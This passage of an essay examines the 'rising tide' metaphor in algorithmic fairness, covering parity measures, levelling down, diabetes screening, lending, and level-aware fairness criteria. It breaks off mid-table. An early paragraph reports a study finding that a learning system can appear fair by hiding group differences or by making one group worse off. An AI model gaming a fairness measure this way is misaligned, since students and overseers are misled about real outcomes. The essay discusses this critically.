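# The rising tide metaphor and fair algorithms that also benefit the advantaged group

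## What does "rising tide" mean in the debate over fair algorithms?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer systems that make predictions or decisions about people treat different groups fairly. Lenders, employers, hospitals, courts and schools all use such systems, and researchers usually test them by comparing groups, for instance by checking whether a system wrongly flags women more often than men. These tests don't fit well when a system benefits everyone. Suppose a tutoring program greatly raises the grades of students who were behind and raises the grades of students who were already ahead by somewhat less. The gap between the groups narrows, but the advantaged group also benefits. People who write about technology in education often call shared gains a "rising tide", after the saying that a rising tide lifts all boats. They use the term in different ways, and whether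 someone considers the tide fair can depend on which meaning they have in mind.

### Two groups and four results

Suppose a college course has two equally large groups of students, and 60% of group A pass while 40% of group B do. The college then starts using a predictive system to decide which students get extra help. We call group A advantaged and group B disadvantaged, which means only that group A had the better average outcome before the system was used. Here are four results the college might see.

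| Result | Group A passes | Group B passes | Change for A | Change for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system | 60% | 40% | – | – | 20 points |
| Closing gap | 80% | 65% | +20 | +25 | 15 points |
| Constant gap | 80% | 60% | +20 | +20 | 20 points |
| Widening gap | 80% | 50% | +20 | +10 | 30 points |
| Levelling down | 45% | 40% | −15 | 0 | 5 points |

With 1,000 students in each group, a closing gap means 200 more passes in group A and 250 more in group B. Levelling down means 150 fewer passes in group A and no change in group B. Economists would call the closing, constant and widening gaps Pareto improvements because at least one group is better off and neither is worse off. An individual student in group A could still do worse while the group's pass rate goes up.

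Levelling down is a practical concern for people who build teaching software. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026), a study of learning systems that make decisions about students step by step, warns that a controller (the part of the system that chooses the next action) can close a gap by making one group worse off. The study also describes an easier way to look fair, in which a model conceals the difference between groups, predicts worse as a result, and changes nothing for the students. The study did not apply its policies to real students, so it does not show how often this happens in classrooms.

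Levelling down leaves the smallest gap in the last column of the table, at 5 points, but it also gives group B the lowest pass rate. The closing gap does better than the constant and widening gaps on both measures, though critics can still object that 20 points of improvement went to students who were already ahead.

All of these changes are measured against the pass rates before the system. Another possible baseline is what the college could have achieved by spending the same money on smaller classes, and an improvement on the earlier pass rates may still fall short of that.

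### How a prediction becomes help

A predictive algorithm estimates something unknown about a person from existing data. Cornell University researchers René Kizilcec and Hansol Lee divide the making and use of such an algorithm into measurement, model learning and action in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (2020), their introduction to the subject for a volume on the ethics of AI in education.

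In the example, the measurement step is the college gathering records of past students. Each record contains features, such as earlier grades and assignments handed in, and the outcome, pass or fail. In the model learning step, a statistical procedure searches those records for a rule f that links features to outcomes. For a new student with features X, the rule gives a probability of failing, f(X). The college flags every student for whom f(X) is greater than a threshold t that it chooses. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags a student with an estimated risk of 0.7 but not one with a risk of 0.3.

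The action step is the first that can affect what students learn or whether they pass, and it can take many forms. Tutoring software may skip a module that a student has probably mastered, without telling the student. An adviser may see a warning on a dashboard and call the student. The same warning can lead a college to give one student a personal tutor and put another on academic probation, and Kizilcec and Lee hold that these two uses may call for different measures of fairness. They also caution against treating predictions as causal claims. Scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, predict college grades, but a preparation course that raises a student's score may not raise their grades to match. Similarly, a high predicted risk of failing does not mean that tutoring will help.

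Differences between groups can enter at any of the three steps. A college admissions model that counts grades in Advanced Placement courses (college-level classes taken in high school) works against students whose schools offer none. A flag may lead an instructor to expect less of a student, who may then do worse. A well-staffed school can do more with a list of flagged students than a school whose staff don't have time to read it.

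The advantaged group is often but not always the majority, because advantage depends on outcomes rather than numbers. If 800 of a college's 1,000 students belonged to group B, it would be the majority and still be disadvantaged. A group's size matters mainly for accuracy, because the procedure has little data on a group with few members in the records. Kizilcec and Lee cite research on dropout prediction in which training data made up mostly of men gave less accurate predictions for women. They also describe a detector of students' emotional states whose developers relied largely on urban students, although more rural schools would later adopt it. Neither case depends on men or urban students having had better results. A disadvantaged majority could therefore have more accurate predictions and a lower pass rate. The example avoids this complication by making groups A and B equal in size.

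### Where the phrase comes from

The saying is older than US president John F. Kennedy's use of it, though most people credit him with it. Barry Popik's *“A rising tide lifts all boats” (Wall Street proverb)*, a collection of dated quotations, includes one from a New Jersey newspaper of January 1910, in which the organisers of a religious campaign use the saying to argue that all religious work will gain from theirs. It then appeared in church columns for years. By 1950 the New England Council, a regional business association, had made it a slogan, and Kennedy's speechwriter Ted Sorensen noticed the council's use of it.

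Kennedy used the line in a 1960 campaign speech in Canton, Ohio, to explain why a politician from Massachusetts had voted for the St. Lawrence Seaway, a shipping route that he called a great asset to Ohio. In *Address in the Assembly Hall at the Paulskirche in Frankfurt*, Kennedy (1963) applied it to trade across the Atlantic. He said that trade agreements had brought prosperity to all who took part and that no member had profited at another's expense. This is close to what economists call a Pareto improvement, and it doesn't specify who gains most.

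Kennedy (1963), in *Remarks at the Arkansas State Fairgrounds in Little Rock*, used "rising tide" to describe a poor state catching up with the nation. He said that Arkansas was growing far faster than the rest of the country, that manufacturing had gained in importance there twice as fast as in the nation since the war, and that income per head lagged less than it used to. "This rising tide", he said, had to continue. He had also used the line about boats that day when dedicating a dam elsewhere in the state. *The myth of the rising tide*, an article from the Minneapolis Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, calls the phrase "a hope, not a guarantee". That doubt is about whether growth reaches everyone. The saying also leaves open whether growth reaches some people more than others.

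Writers on education technology gave the phrase a much narrower sense. In *Open Educational Resources Expand Educational Inequalities*, published by Educational Technology Debate in December 2011, the education researcher Justin Reich drew two diagrams of what free online teaching materials might do for rich and poor students. Everyone benefits in both, but low-income students benefit more in the one labelled "closing gaps", and wealthy students benefit more in the one labelled "rising tide".

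Reich's example was Khan Academy, a free library of instructional videos. In the closing-gaps story, the videos add little for students in wealthy schools, who may already have excellent teachers and plenty of materials, and help students with novice teachers and few resources much more. But teachers in wealthy schools also have smaller classes, more preparation time and better technical support, and they can assume that every child has broadband at home. They can use the videos to rebuild their lessons, having students watch the explanation at home and work on problems in class. Teachers without those conditions can do much less with the same videos, so in terms of prediction and action, the difference arises in the action.

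Reich granted that the second story is still a good one under the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice. But he worried that it might hold in general, in which case almost any technology that does not single out particular students for help will do more for the wealthy, even when it is free. His evidence came from wikis, websites that a class can edit together, which wealthier schools created more often and kept going longer. He did not think that wikis had harmed low-income students. In the same post in which he gave "rising tide" its critical sense, he also rejected levelling down, which here would mean that nobody in a class uses technology because some students lack access. He wrote that this would be fair within the classroom but not within the society.

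Reich (2012), in *Will Free Education Technology Benefit the Rich?*, told both stories again in a column for a wider readership and described technology in the second as an "accelerant" to inequities that schools already have. Hansen and Reich (2015), in *Democratizing Education?*, then brought the diagrams to a scientific journal. They studied free online courses from Harvard and MIT and found enrolment and completion patterns that looked more like a rising tide than a closing gap. They objected that people who talk of "democratizing" education promise broad benefits without specifying how those benefits will be distributed. Their figure has two panels, with educational outcomes on the vertical axis and the arrival of a technological innovation marked on the horizontal one. Separate lines show students of high and low socioeconomic status. Both lines rise in both panels, but they converge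 under "Closing Gaps" and diverge under "Rising Tide".

The figure illustrates two hypotheses and plots no data. None of its panels shows the lines staying parallel or either group losing.

### From online courses to algorithms

Kizilcec and Lee adapted the two panels in a September 2020 draft. The innovation became the use of an algorithmic system, with mathematics tutoring as the example, and the two lines became an advantaged and a disadvantaged group, whatever the source of the advantage. They kept Reich's labels, so "rising tide" in the draft means only a widening gap. A second pair of panels, next to these, illustrated equality and equity between individuals.

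Education researchers often use "equality" and "equity", and in more than one way. For Kizilcec and Lee, an innovation achieves equality in its impact if everyone benefits by the same amount, whatever their starting point. It achieves equity if people with lower outcomes benefit more, so that existing gaps close. They note that both ideas apply to groups as well as individuals. Both definitions are about gains, so "equality" can be slightly misleading here. The constant gap in the table satisfies it because each group gains 20 points, yet 80% of group A pass and only 60% of group B. The closing gap moves toward equity by shrinking from 20 points to 15, but whether it achieves equity depends on whether "close" means narrow or disappear entirely.

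Kizilcec and Lee write that "most observers" would consider a widening gap less fair than a closing one, but certainly fairer than a result in which the disadvantaged group gains nothing or even loses. They add that most would also see different levels of fairness in equality and equity, though they do not specify in the draft which is fairer. They offer these as plausible judgements and cite no survey of what people think.

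Under this ranking, the widening gap in the table (80% and 50%) should count as fairer than levelling down (45% and 40%), even though it leaves the groups six times as far apart. This is because group B gains nothing from levelling down. Kizilcec and Lee assume a technology that is beneficial in general and probably did not have such a case in mind. But the ranking they describe depends first on whether the disadvantaged group is better off than before, and only then on how its gain compares with the other group's.

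Kizilcec and Lee conclude from this ranking that fairness should be measured "on a continuous and not binary scale". This is reasonable, because if one result can be fairer than another while neither is perfectly fair, then fairness comes in degrees, and whether an algorithm is fair depends on what it is compared with. On this view, the closing gap is fairer than the constant gap and less fair than a result of 80% for both groups. But the ranking only puts the results in order. It doesn't determine how much fairer 65% for group B is than 60%, or how many points the gap would have to narrow to make up for a smaller gain to everyone. A college deciding whether to switch the system on also needs a yes or a no, so somebody must still choose how fair is fair enough.

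A version of the chapter from April 2021 has three panels, for closing, constant and widening gaps between groups. This improves on the draft, which showed groups only with closing or widening gaps and left the constant gap to the panels about individuals. The new version also stops calling the widening case "rising tide", except in a later passage on individual fairness, the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly. There Kizilcec and Lee remark that a system can follow this principle and still fall short of fairness between groups, for example by producing a "rising tide scenario" as in their first figure. No panel of that figure has the name any longer, so a reader who knows the proverb could easily think the phrase describes a good outcome.

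*Beyond “Fairness”* (2021), a chapter in the same volume, makes a more basic criticism. It cites Kizilcec and Lee as an example of work that treats bias as neatly quantifiable, a difference between demographic groups with error bars. The criticism has some force against the panels, where the two lines start at different heights without explanation. Comparing their slopes can't show whether group B began at 40% because of weaker schools, biased grading or something else, and the reason matters a good deal. Kizilcec and Lee acknowledge the hazard of treating the status quo as fixed, which they consider especially unfair when low scores come from a biased teacher or scoring system. They also caution that averages can hide differences in how outcomes spread within each group. Group B's rise from 40% to 65% could come entirely from students who were just short of passing, with no change for those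 furthest behind.

### One phrase for three different results

In everyday speech, a rising tide is any gain that everybody shares, whether the gap between groups closes, stays constant or widens. A real tide lifts every boat in the harbour by about the same height, so the most literal reading would be a constant gap. In Kennedy's Arkansas example, the gap was closing, while Reich's diagram shows it widening. The phrase can also describe a growing problem, as in the heading "A Rising Tide of Inequality" in EdSurge's *From Good Intentions to Real Shortcomings* (2017), an article on technology and unequal schooling.

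Much of the apparent disagreement over whether a rising tide is fair comes from people using the term for different results. One person defends it with 80% and 65% in mind, while another, who has read the education literature, attacks it with 80% and 50% in mind. They might agree about both results if they saw the numbers. Reich later used a less ambiguous name. *The Edtech Matthew Effect* (Reich, 2020) borrows a term from sociology that goes back to a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, which says that those who have will receive more. Reich was still teaching the problem under that name at MIT in spring 2024, though "widening gap" conveys the same meaning without the biblical reference.

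Clearer names do not remove every dispute. Tom Vander Ark, a former head of education at the Gates Foundation, answered Reich's original post soon after the diagrams began to circulate. In *OER and the Achievement Gap*, he accepted the forecast that technology would probably widen the achievement gap, because well-supported students at the top would learn more and faster. He still saw good news, because the technology would also "lift the floor" for every student and leave more young people ready for college and work. Both men have the same result in mind, something like 80% and 50%, but they disagree about how much the larger gain at the top should count against the smaller gain at the bottom.

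They did not disagree about closing the gap. Wealthy students also gain in Reich's hopeful diagram, and he did not object to that. He wanted developers and funders to start with the students in greatest need, and he was sure that all students would eventually benefit from such experiments.

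## What do the usual fairness measures say about an algorithm that helps everyone?

Reich and Vander Ark argued about how much each group of students ends up learning. Researchers who test an algorithm for fairness usually look at an earlier stage, checking whom it flags and how often it is wrong. Most of their tests are parity measures, which only check whether some rate is equal across groups. An algorithm that improves results for every group can pass or fail such a test for reasons that have little to do with how much anyone gained.

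### Three rates that can be equal

The example college has 1,000 students in each group. Without help, 400 students in group A and 600 in group B would fail. The system has to flag students for tutoring before anyone knows who they are. Suppose its flags turn out like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail, flagged | 300 | 450 |
| Would fail, not flagged | 100 | 150 |
| Would pass, flagged | 120 | 80 |
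| Would pass, not flagged | 480 | 320 |

Let D = 1 mean that the system flags a student, Y = 1 that the student would fail without help, and S the student's group. The simplest parity measure compares how often the system flags people in each group:

P(D = 1 | S = A) = P(D = 1 | S = B)

This test is commonly called equal decision rates, demographic parity or independence. The college's system fails it because the system flags 42% of group A (420 students) and 53% of group B (530 students).

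Equal error rates, or separation, means that the system is equally likely to flag two students who would have the same result without help, whichever group they belong to:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, S = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, S = B), for y = 1 and y = 0

The system passes this test because in both groups it finds 75% of the students who would fail (300 of 400 and 450 of 600) and wrongly flags 20% of those who would pass (120 of 600 and 80 of 400). Some researchers require equal rates only for y = 1, the students who actually need help, and call that equal opportunity.

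Sufficiency means that a flag, or the lack of one, carries the same information in both groups:

P(Y = 1 | D = d, S = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = d, S = B), for d = 1 and d = 0

The system fails this measure because 71% of the students it flags in group A would have failed (300 of 420), compared with 85% in group B (450 of 530). For systems that give a score instead of a flag, the matching requirement is calibration, which means that among students with a score of 0.7, for example, about 70% should fail in each group.

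Unless its predictions are perfect, the college can't satisfy both separation and sufficiency. Let b be the share of a group that would fail, r the share of those students whom the system flags, and w the share of the other students whom it flags. The share of flagged students who would fail is then br / (br + (1 − b)w). If r and w are the same for both groups but b differs, this share must also differ.

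Somebody must therefore choose among the measures, and Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues (2018), in *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity*, base the choice on the harm that each kind of error does. One of their examples is a hospital system that warns staff about patients who may soon need intensive care. If the system misses a larger share of the Black patients who are getting worse than of other patients who are, the hospital should want equal sensitivity, which is the share of true cases that the system finds. If false alarms lead to harmful procedures such as unnecessary biopsies, the hospital should want equal false alarm rates. If alerts about Black patients are wrong more often, staff may learn to ignore them, which is a reason to want equally reliable alerts.

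This is sensible advice about errors, but none of the three formulas includes the pass rate after tutoring, which is the subject of the rising tide question.

### Equal errors with unequal gains

Suppose that tutoring only makes a difference to flagged students who would otherwise fail, and that it never does harm. A group's gain in its pass rate is then

gain = b × r × e

where e is the share of those flagged students whom tutoring gets through the course. In group A, with e at two-thirds, the gain is 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.67, or 20 points, and the pass rate rises from 60% to 80%.

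The system correctly flagged 450 students in group B. If tutoring helps 250 of them pass, group B's pass rate rises to 65% and the gap narrows from 20 points to 15. If it helps 200 pass, the rate is 60% and the gap stays at 20 points. If it helps only 100 pass, perhaps because group B's students have jobs and miss sessions, the rate is 50% and the gap widens to 30 points. The table of counts is the same in all three cases, so every parity measure above has the same value in each.

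A system can also fail the test of equal error rates and still narrow the gap. Suppose it still flags 75% of the students who would fail in group A, but only 60% in group B, or 360 of 600. If tutoring helps two-thirds of these students pass in each group, group A gains 200 passes and group B gains 240, and the gap narrows to 16 points. Group B gains more because more of its students were going to fail.

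The test is still useful. At 75%, the system would have flagged another 90 of those students in group B, and 60 of them would have passed. The unequal error rate points to a real loss compared with a better system, though group B is much better off than it was at the start.

Rajkomar and colleagues give medical reasons why equal performance need not lead to equal outcomes. A treatment may work less well for a group that researchers have studied less. Clinicians who know that a model is weak for some patients may compensate by watching those patients more closely. Forcing equality can also backfire. Lowering the threshold for Black patients finds more of those in danger, but it also produces more false alarms, which staff may start to dismiss. In Stanford HAI's *When Algorithmic Fairness Fixes Fail*, Nigam Shah, a Stanford professor of medicine, says it "might be wishful thinking" to assume,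 as people often do, that correcting the errors in a prediction will also correct who receives the benefit.

### What a gap leaves out

An obvious remedy is to compare the outcomes themselves. Let uA and uB be the two pass rates and G = |uA − uB| the gap between them. If both groups gain the same amount k, the new gap is |(uA + k) − (uB + k)|, which is G again. When the college goes from 60% and 40% to 80% and 60%, 400 more students pass and G does not move. A rule that looks only at G also ranks 45% and 40% above 80% and 65%, because 5 is less than 15. It ranks a college where everybody fails level with one where everybody passes. (G is a difference, and a ratio can give another answer, but a ratio has the same trouble with levels.)

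Hardly anyone would minimise a gap and care about nothing else. Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, describe the usual procedure, in which the designer sets a tolerance δ and looks for the rule f with the lowest expected cost of errors, R(f), among those whose gap is small enough:

minimise R(f) subject to |gap(f)| ≤ δ

Their gap is a difference in decision or error rates, but a college could apply the same procedure to pass rates and maximise the number of passes. This is much better than minimising G, because it would choose pass rates of 75% and 66% over 45% and 40%. It still fails when every good option has a gap above the tolerance. If the college sets δ at 10 points and can choose only from the results in the first section's table, levelling down is the only option left.

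Averages have the opposite weakness, because they hide the gap between groups. Pass rates of 80% and 50% have the same average as 65% and 65%. Any reasonable judgement requires both pass rates, and usually the baseline as well.

### Treating similar students similarly

Individual fairness compares individuals rather than group rates. Suppose the college tutors every poorly prepared student and nobody else, all of these students would fail without tutoring, and half of them pass with it. Two equally prepared students then get the same help and have the same chance of passing, whichever group they belong to. Because group A has 400 poorly prepared students and group B has 600, the pass rates rise to 80% and 70%. The college satisfies individual fairness, but a 10-point gap remains because more students in group B arrived poorly prepared.

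Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, in *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, treat individual fairness as a narrow view of equal opportunity. On this view, an employer who hires by relevant training has done nothing wrong if hiring rates differ between groups, and has no duty to change them. They think the principle requires little more than consistency, since someone still has to decide what makes two people similar. An employer looking for cheap labour could count applicants as similar if they would accept the same low salary. Kizilcec and Lee raise the same problem for students, where the result depends on which characteristics a college has on record and how it combines them.

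The textbook chapter also describes a middle position: decision makers should sometimes treat people who seem different as if they were similar, because the difference comes from past injustice or bad luck. A college that took this position might discount some of the difference in preparation and give group B more help. This would close more of the gap, but it would also mean treating two equally prepared students differently.

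One reason to keep comparing groups despite these problems is that some disadvantages accumulate. An employer who turns away left-handed applicants is being arbitrary, but those applicants can apply elsewhere. Race and gender have affected people's chances in work, schooling, credit and housing at the same time, so a racial or gender gap in one of these areas adds to gaps in the others.

### How fairness methods level down

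Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, accuse the field of "strict egalitarianism by default", meaning that researchers have adopted strict egalitarianism without arguing for it. A strict egalitarian values equality for its own sake, so a smaller gap is an improvement in at least one respect even if nobody is better off. Philosophers have a well-known objection to this view, called the levelling-down objection. Most machine learning researchers define fairness as a smaller gap between groups, achieved with as little loss of accuracy as possible, and this definition doesn't distinguish between raising one group and lowering the other.

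Their example is cancer screening, and because they give no figures, the ones here are invented. A system finds 90 of every 100 cancers in one group and 70 of every 100 in another. Engineers could equalise the rates by gathering better data on the second group, which is slow and expensive. They could lower the threshold for that group and accept more false alarms. Or they could raise the threshold for the first group until the system finds only 70 of every 100 cancers there too. This last change satisfies equal opportunity exactly, but it misses 20 more of every 100 cancers in the first group and does nothing for patients in the second.

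Mittelstadt and colleagues allow that levelling down could sometimes be justified, but they complain that researchers rarely take and report the measurements that could justify it. Many papers give only overall accuracy and the size of the gap, so readers can't tell which group's results changed.

In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found that fairness methods can do worse than ordinary levelling down by reducing accuracy for both groups. They trained neural networks on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to recognise features such as eyeglasses, and compared accuracy for people the dataset marks as male with accuracy for everyone else. They tested a range of existing fairness methods, such as oversampling, which shows the network more examples of some groups, and adding a penalty for unequal error rates. Most of the methods improved the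 standard fairness measures, but all of them reduced accuracy for the group that already had the lower accuracy, and reduced it even more for the other group.

Their explanation begins with the fact that a large network can fit its training images almost perfectly. If it makes hardly any errors on those images, its error rates there are already equal, and a penalty for inequality has nothing to correct. The gap only appears on new images. Zietlow and colleagues divide each group's error into noise in the labels (N), bias from systematic misfit (B) and variance (V), the error that comes from having learned from one particular sample. The gap is then

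|(N_A + B_A + V_A) − (N_B + B_B + V_B)|

In their setting the noise and bias terms are close to zero, so the gap in error between the groups is roughly the difference in their variances, |V_A − V_B|. Training on more varied examples of the group with the higher error would lower its variance and narrow the gap. Making the network worse for everyone can also narrow it, since a system that guesses at random has equal error rates for both groups. Kizilcec and Lee similarly observe that a college that admits students by random number generator is arbitrary but unbiased.

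Zietlow and colleagues generated synthetic faces for the training data, choosing at each step the group with the worst results. In one test with 10,000 real images, the lower of the two groups' accuracies rose from 85.68% to 85.93%, and overall accuracy rose from 89.41% to 89.57%. But the gap in equal opportunity widened from 23.18 points to 25.00. The gains are tiny, and in another comparison their method found a smaller share of true cases than the ordinary network did. Still, anyone who judged the method by the equal opportunity gap would have rejected a change that helped the worse-served group.

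The experiment shows that a better score on a fairness measure can come with worse results for everyone the measure compares. It measured performance gaps on photographs of celebrities, so it can't show how often fairness methods hurt people in schools or hospitals. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) relates fairness methods to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

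### Screening for diabetes

*Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) argues that popular fairness constraints can leave all groups worse off. It draws on a more technical treatment, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2018). To show how parity can harm patients, the 2023 paper estimates the risk of type 2 diabetes using US health survey data from about 18,000 people aged 18 to 70. Screening takes time and money, but earlier research suggested that patients typically benefit from it if their risk is above 1.5%.

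If that threshold applies to everyone and the model uses age, body mass index and race or ethnicity, 76% of white patients qualify for screening, compared with 88% of Black, 90% of Hispanic and 93% of Asian patients. These rates differ because the groups have different levels of risk. To equalise the rates, a health service could screen the 85% of each group with the highest risk. The threshold would fall to about 1% for white patients and rise to about 2.5% for Asian patients. White patients with a risk between 1% and 1.5% would then get a test whose burdens probably outweigh its benefits for them, while Asian patients with a risk of 2% would miss a test they should have.

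Equalising error rates has much the same effect. Under the single threshold, screening misses 1.7% of white patients who have diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients who do. Thresholds of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would bring both figures to 0.7%. The service would again screen some low-risk white patients and fail to screen some high-risk Asian patients.

Leaving race and ethnicity out of the model, as people often recommend for fairness, also causes errors in both directions. The model without race gives a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 a risk score of 1.15%, too low for screening, although close to 2% of Asian patients with that score have diabetes. It gives a 40-year-old white patient with an index of 20.5 a score of 1.9%, when the true risk is 1.3%. Overall, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening expected to benefit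 them, and about 9% of white patients would get one expected to leave them worse off.

The US could afford to screen every adult if doctors advised it, so testing one patient doesn't prevent another from being tested. This makes the example a strong one against parity, because the Asian patients who miss out on tests under equal decision rates don't free up tests that white patients need.

### When the system can't use group membership

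Yang and colleagues asked when fairness constraints level down. They considered the best possible rule under each constraint, so their results don't depend on bad data or poor training. They define the advantaged group as the one with the higher rate under the original rule, such as a higher loan approval rate. This is often, but not always, the group with better outcomes.

They proved that if the system may use group membership, a constraint never lowers the disadvantaged group's rate or raises the advantaged group's. This is because the best rule moves the two groups' thresholds in opposite directions. For equal decision rates, a threshold c becomes c + λ/P(S = A) for the advantaged group and c − λ/P(S = B) for the disadvantaged group, where λ grows as the constraint tightens. With equally sized groups, c = 0.5, and λ = 0.05, the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.4, respectively.

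This result is about rates, and a higher rate isn't always good for people. When a lender lowers its threshold, the borrowers it adds are less likely to repay than those it already accepted, and a default can damage their credit. The theorem is consistent with the diabetes figures for the same reason. Equalizing decision rates raises the screening rate for white patients, who had the lowest rate, but the extra tests go to people who are better off without them.

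Many lenders can't use separate thresholds because the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lending decisions that explicitly depend on race or gender. A system that doesn't know an applicant's group can only change its decisions for everyone with the same profile, which can hurt both groups. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 400 of 1,000 in group B. The approved applicants include 400 people with the same profile, 300 from group A and 100 from group B. Of these 400, 52% would repay, just above the lender's cut-off of 50%. If the lender rejects everyone with this profile, it approves 300 people from each group, so both approval rates fall to 30%.

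The lender could also equalise the rates at 700 approvals per group by accepting a profile it had been rejecting, with 100 applicants from group A and 300 from group B. But if only 30% of the applicants with this second profile would repay, approving them costs the lender far more than rejecting the first profile, so the best rule under the constraint levels down. If the repayment rates were 70% for the first profile and 48% for the second, the best rule would level up instead. Yang and colleagues call people like the 100 rejected group B applicants with the first profile "masked" candidates, because they belong to the disadvantaged group but their profiles resemble those of the advantaged group.

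Parity therefore doesn't have to level everyone down. But if the algorithm is banned from using group membership, a rule meant to protect people from discrimination, a parity constraint can then lower the disadvantaged group's rate.

### Replies to the charge

One reply is that the levelling-down objection treats the original algorithm as a neutral baseline. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that algorithms are not neutral processes that discover who deserves what, since people build them and their choices affect the results. If a hiring model overrated the advantaged group, lowering that group's selection rate corrects an error and takes away nothing its members had a claim to. I think this is right about jobs and places that the model allocated wrongly, but it doesn't help with the cancer example, where the patients who lose a diagnosis do have cancer.

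The reply is stronger when the records are biased. Rajkomar and colleagues imagine a model that decides which patients with chest pain should go straight to a heart procedure. If doctors used to send too few Black women for it, the model will learn to do the same, and its predictions will look accurate against those records. Equal decision rates might then be fairer than equal accuracy, even though they seem to make the model worse. The same problem arose in the diabetes study. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model only on doctors' diagnoses, it underestimated the risk for every group, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. They could avoid this because the survey included blood tests. Colleges seldom have an equally objective measure of whether a student has learned the material.

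Some people also object on principle to using race in medical decisions, or worry that doing so encourages false beliefs about innate differences. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues consider this position defensible, provided that its supporters acknowledge how it may harm patients. They see a much weaker case for equalising error rates in diabetes screening, which is hard to justify by its results. But they find error rates useful for detecting problems in other systems. For example, speech recognition software has made twice as many errors with Black speakers as with white ones. Since there is no reason to expect one group's speech to be inherently harder to transcribe, the difference suggests that the developers used too little data from Black speakers.

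### Measures that take levels into account

If gaps alone can mislead, a fairness measure should also reflect how well each group does. Researchers have proposed several such measures. The table applies them to the results in the running example. Group A's pass rate comes first, and the baseline is 60% and 40%.

| Criterion | 80/65 | 80/60 | 80/50 | 45/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap | second | third | last | best |
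| Equal benefit (weak equal outcomes) | arguable | yes | no | no |
| Equalized outcomes (strong equal outcomes) | yes | no | no | no |
| Minimum pass rate of 60% | yes | yes | no | no |
| Minimax | best | second | third | last |
| Positive-sum fairness | yes | yes | yes | no |

Rajkomar and colleagues consider equal patient outcomes the most critical aspect of fairness, and they define a weak and a strong form. The weak form, equal benefit, requires that both groups benefit similarly from a model. The strong form, equalized outcomes, requires that both groups benefit and that any disparity in outcomes becomes smaller. Equalized outcomes is the only yes-or-no criterion in the table that the closing gap meets and the other three results fail, although minimax also ranks the closing gap first. It also explicitly requires that the advantaged group benefit.

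The strong form is a poor guide to how good a result is, though. A change from 60% and 40% to 61% and 42% satisfies it, because both groups gain and the gap falls by a point. But a change to 80% and 59% fails because the gap grows by a point, even though group B gains 19 points instead of 2. Taken literally, the strong form also excludes a program that raises group B to 60% and leaves group A where it was, although this closes the gap and harms nobody. A college also can't check outcomes before it has any. Rajkomar and colleagues concede that it may be hard to know in advance whether a general intervention will help one group more, and recommend also looking at performance and allocation, which people can assess beforehand.

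Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, in which a designer sets a level m that every group must reach, such as a minimum share of cancers found, instead of requiring two rates to match. Lowering the better-served group's rate doesn't help meet this requirement, so the incentive to level down disappears. In the example, where I have applied the idea to pass rates, a minimum of 60% permits the closing and constant gaps, while a minimum of 50% also permits the widening gap. The result depends almost entirely on where the designer sets m, and the size of the gap above that level makes no difference. Some rates are also easy to game, since a screening system that flags everybody finds every cancer in every group.

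Minimax fairness has no fixed minimum. It aims to make the worst group's result as good as possible, or in the version that Zietlow and colleagues give for predictions, to find the rule that minimises the highest error rate among the groups:

min over rules of [max over groups g of P(prediction is wrong | g)]

*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana and colleagues, 2021) presents algorithms for this and cases where it did better than equalising errors. With pass rates in place of error rates, minimax ranks results by group B's rate as long as group B is behind, so 65% ranks above 60%, which ranks above 50%. But pass rates of 60% for group A and 40% for group B tie with 45% and 40%, because group B's rate is the same in both. Minimax alone would therefore give the college no reason to avoid lowering group A's rate by 15 points without helping group B. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez and colleagues,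 2020) deals with this by also requiring that no group could do better without another doing worse.

Even with that condition, minimax can favor a small gain for the worst group over a much larger loss for the others. It ranks accuracies of 66% and 66% above 95% and 65%, although one group loses 29 points and the other gains only one. In a milder case from the experiments on face photographs, Zietlow and colleagues divided people into four groups by gender and by whether they had the feature in question. With the full training set, their method raised the worst group's accuracy from 61.74% to 68.06% but lowered overall accuracy from 87.37% to 85.77%. Many people would accept that exchange, but their reasons would have to come from outside minimax, which would favor the same choice for almost any loss in the other groups' accuracy.

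Positive-sum fairness is the least strict about gaps. Belhadj and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Positive-Sum Fairness* for software that reads chest X-rays. They accept a larger performance gap if performance improves and no group gets worse results. If the college applies this standard to pass rates, it may adopt any of the three rising tides in the table, including the one Reich warned about. It may also raise group A's pass rate from 60% to 99% while group B's rises from 40% to 41%.

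## Can the same change close a gap on one measure and widen it on another?

Several of these criteria depend on whether a gap has shrunk, and the answer can depend on how the gap is calculated. When the college's pass rates rise from 60% to 80% for group A and from 40% to 65% for group B, the difference between them falls from 20 percentage points to 15. But group B's failure rate goes from 1.5 times group A's (60% versus 40%) to 1.75 times (35% versus 20%). A newspaper could accurately report either that the system had narrowed the gap or that it had widened it.

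### Four measures of one result

An absolute gap is one rate minus the other, and a relative gap is one rate divided by the other. The college can calculate two relative gaps, one from pass rates and one from failure rates. Statisticians also use the odds ratio. The odds of passing are the pass rate divided by the failure rate. Before the system, the odds were 1.5 for group A (60/40) and 0.67 for group B (40/60), so group A's odds were 2.25 times group B's. Afterwards, the odds are 4 for group A and 1.86 for group B, and the ratio falls to about 2.15.

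| Measure | Before (60/40) | Closing gap (80/65) | Constant gap (80/60) | Gap shrinks if B passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's pass rate minus B's | 20 points | 15 points | 20 points | 60% |
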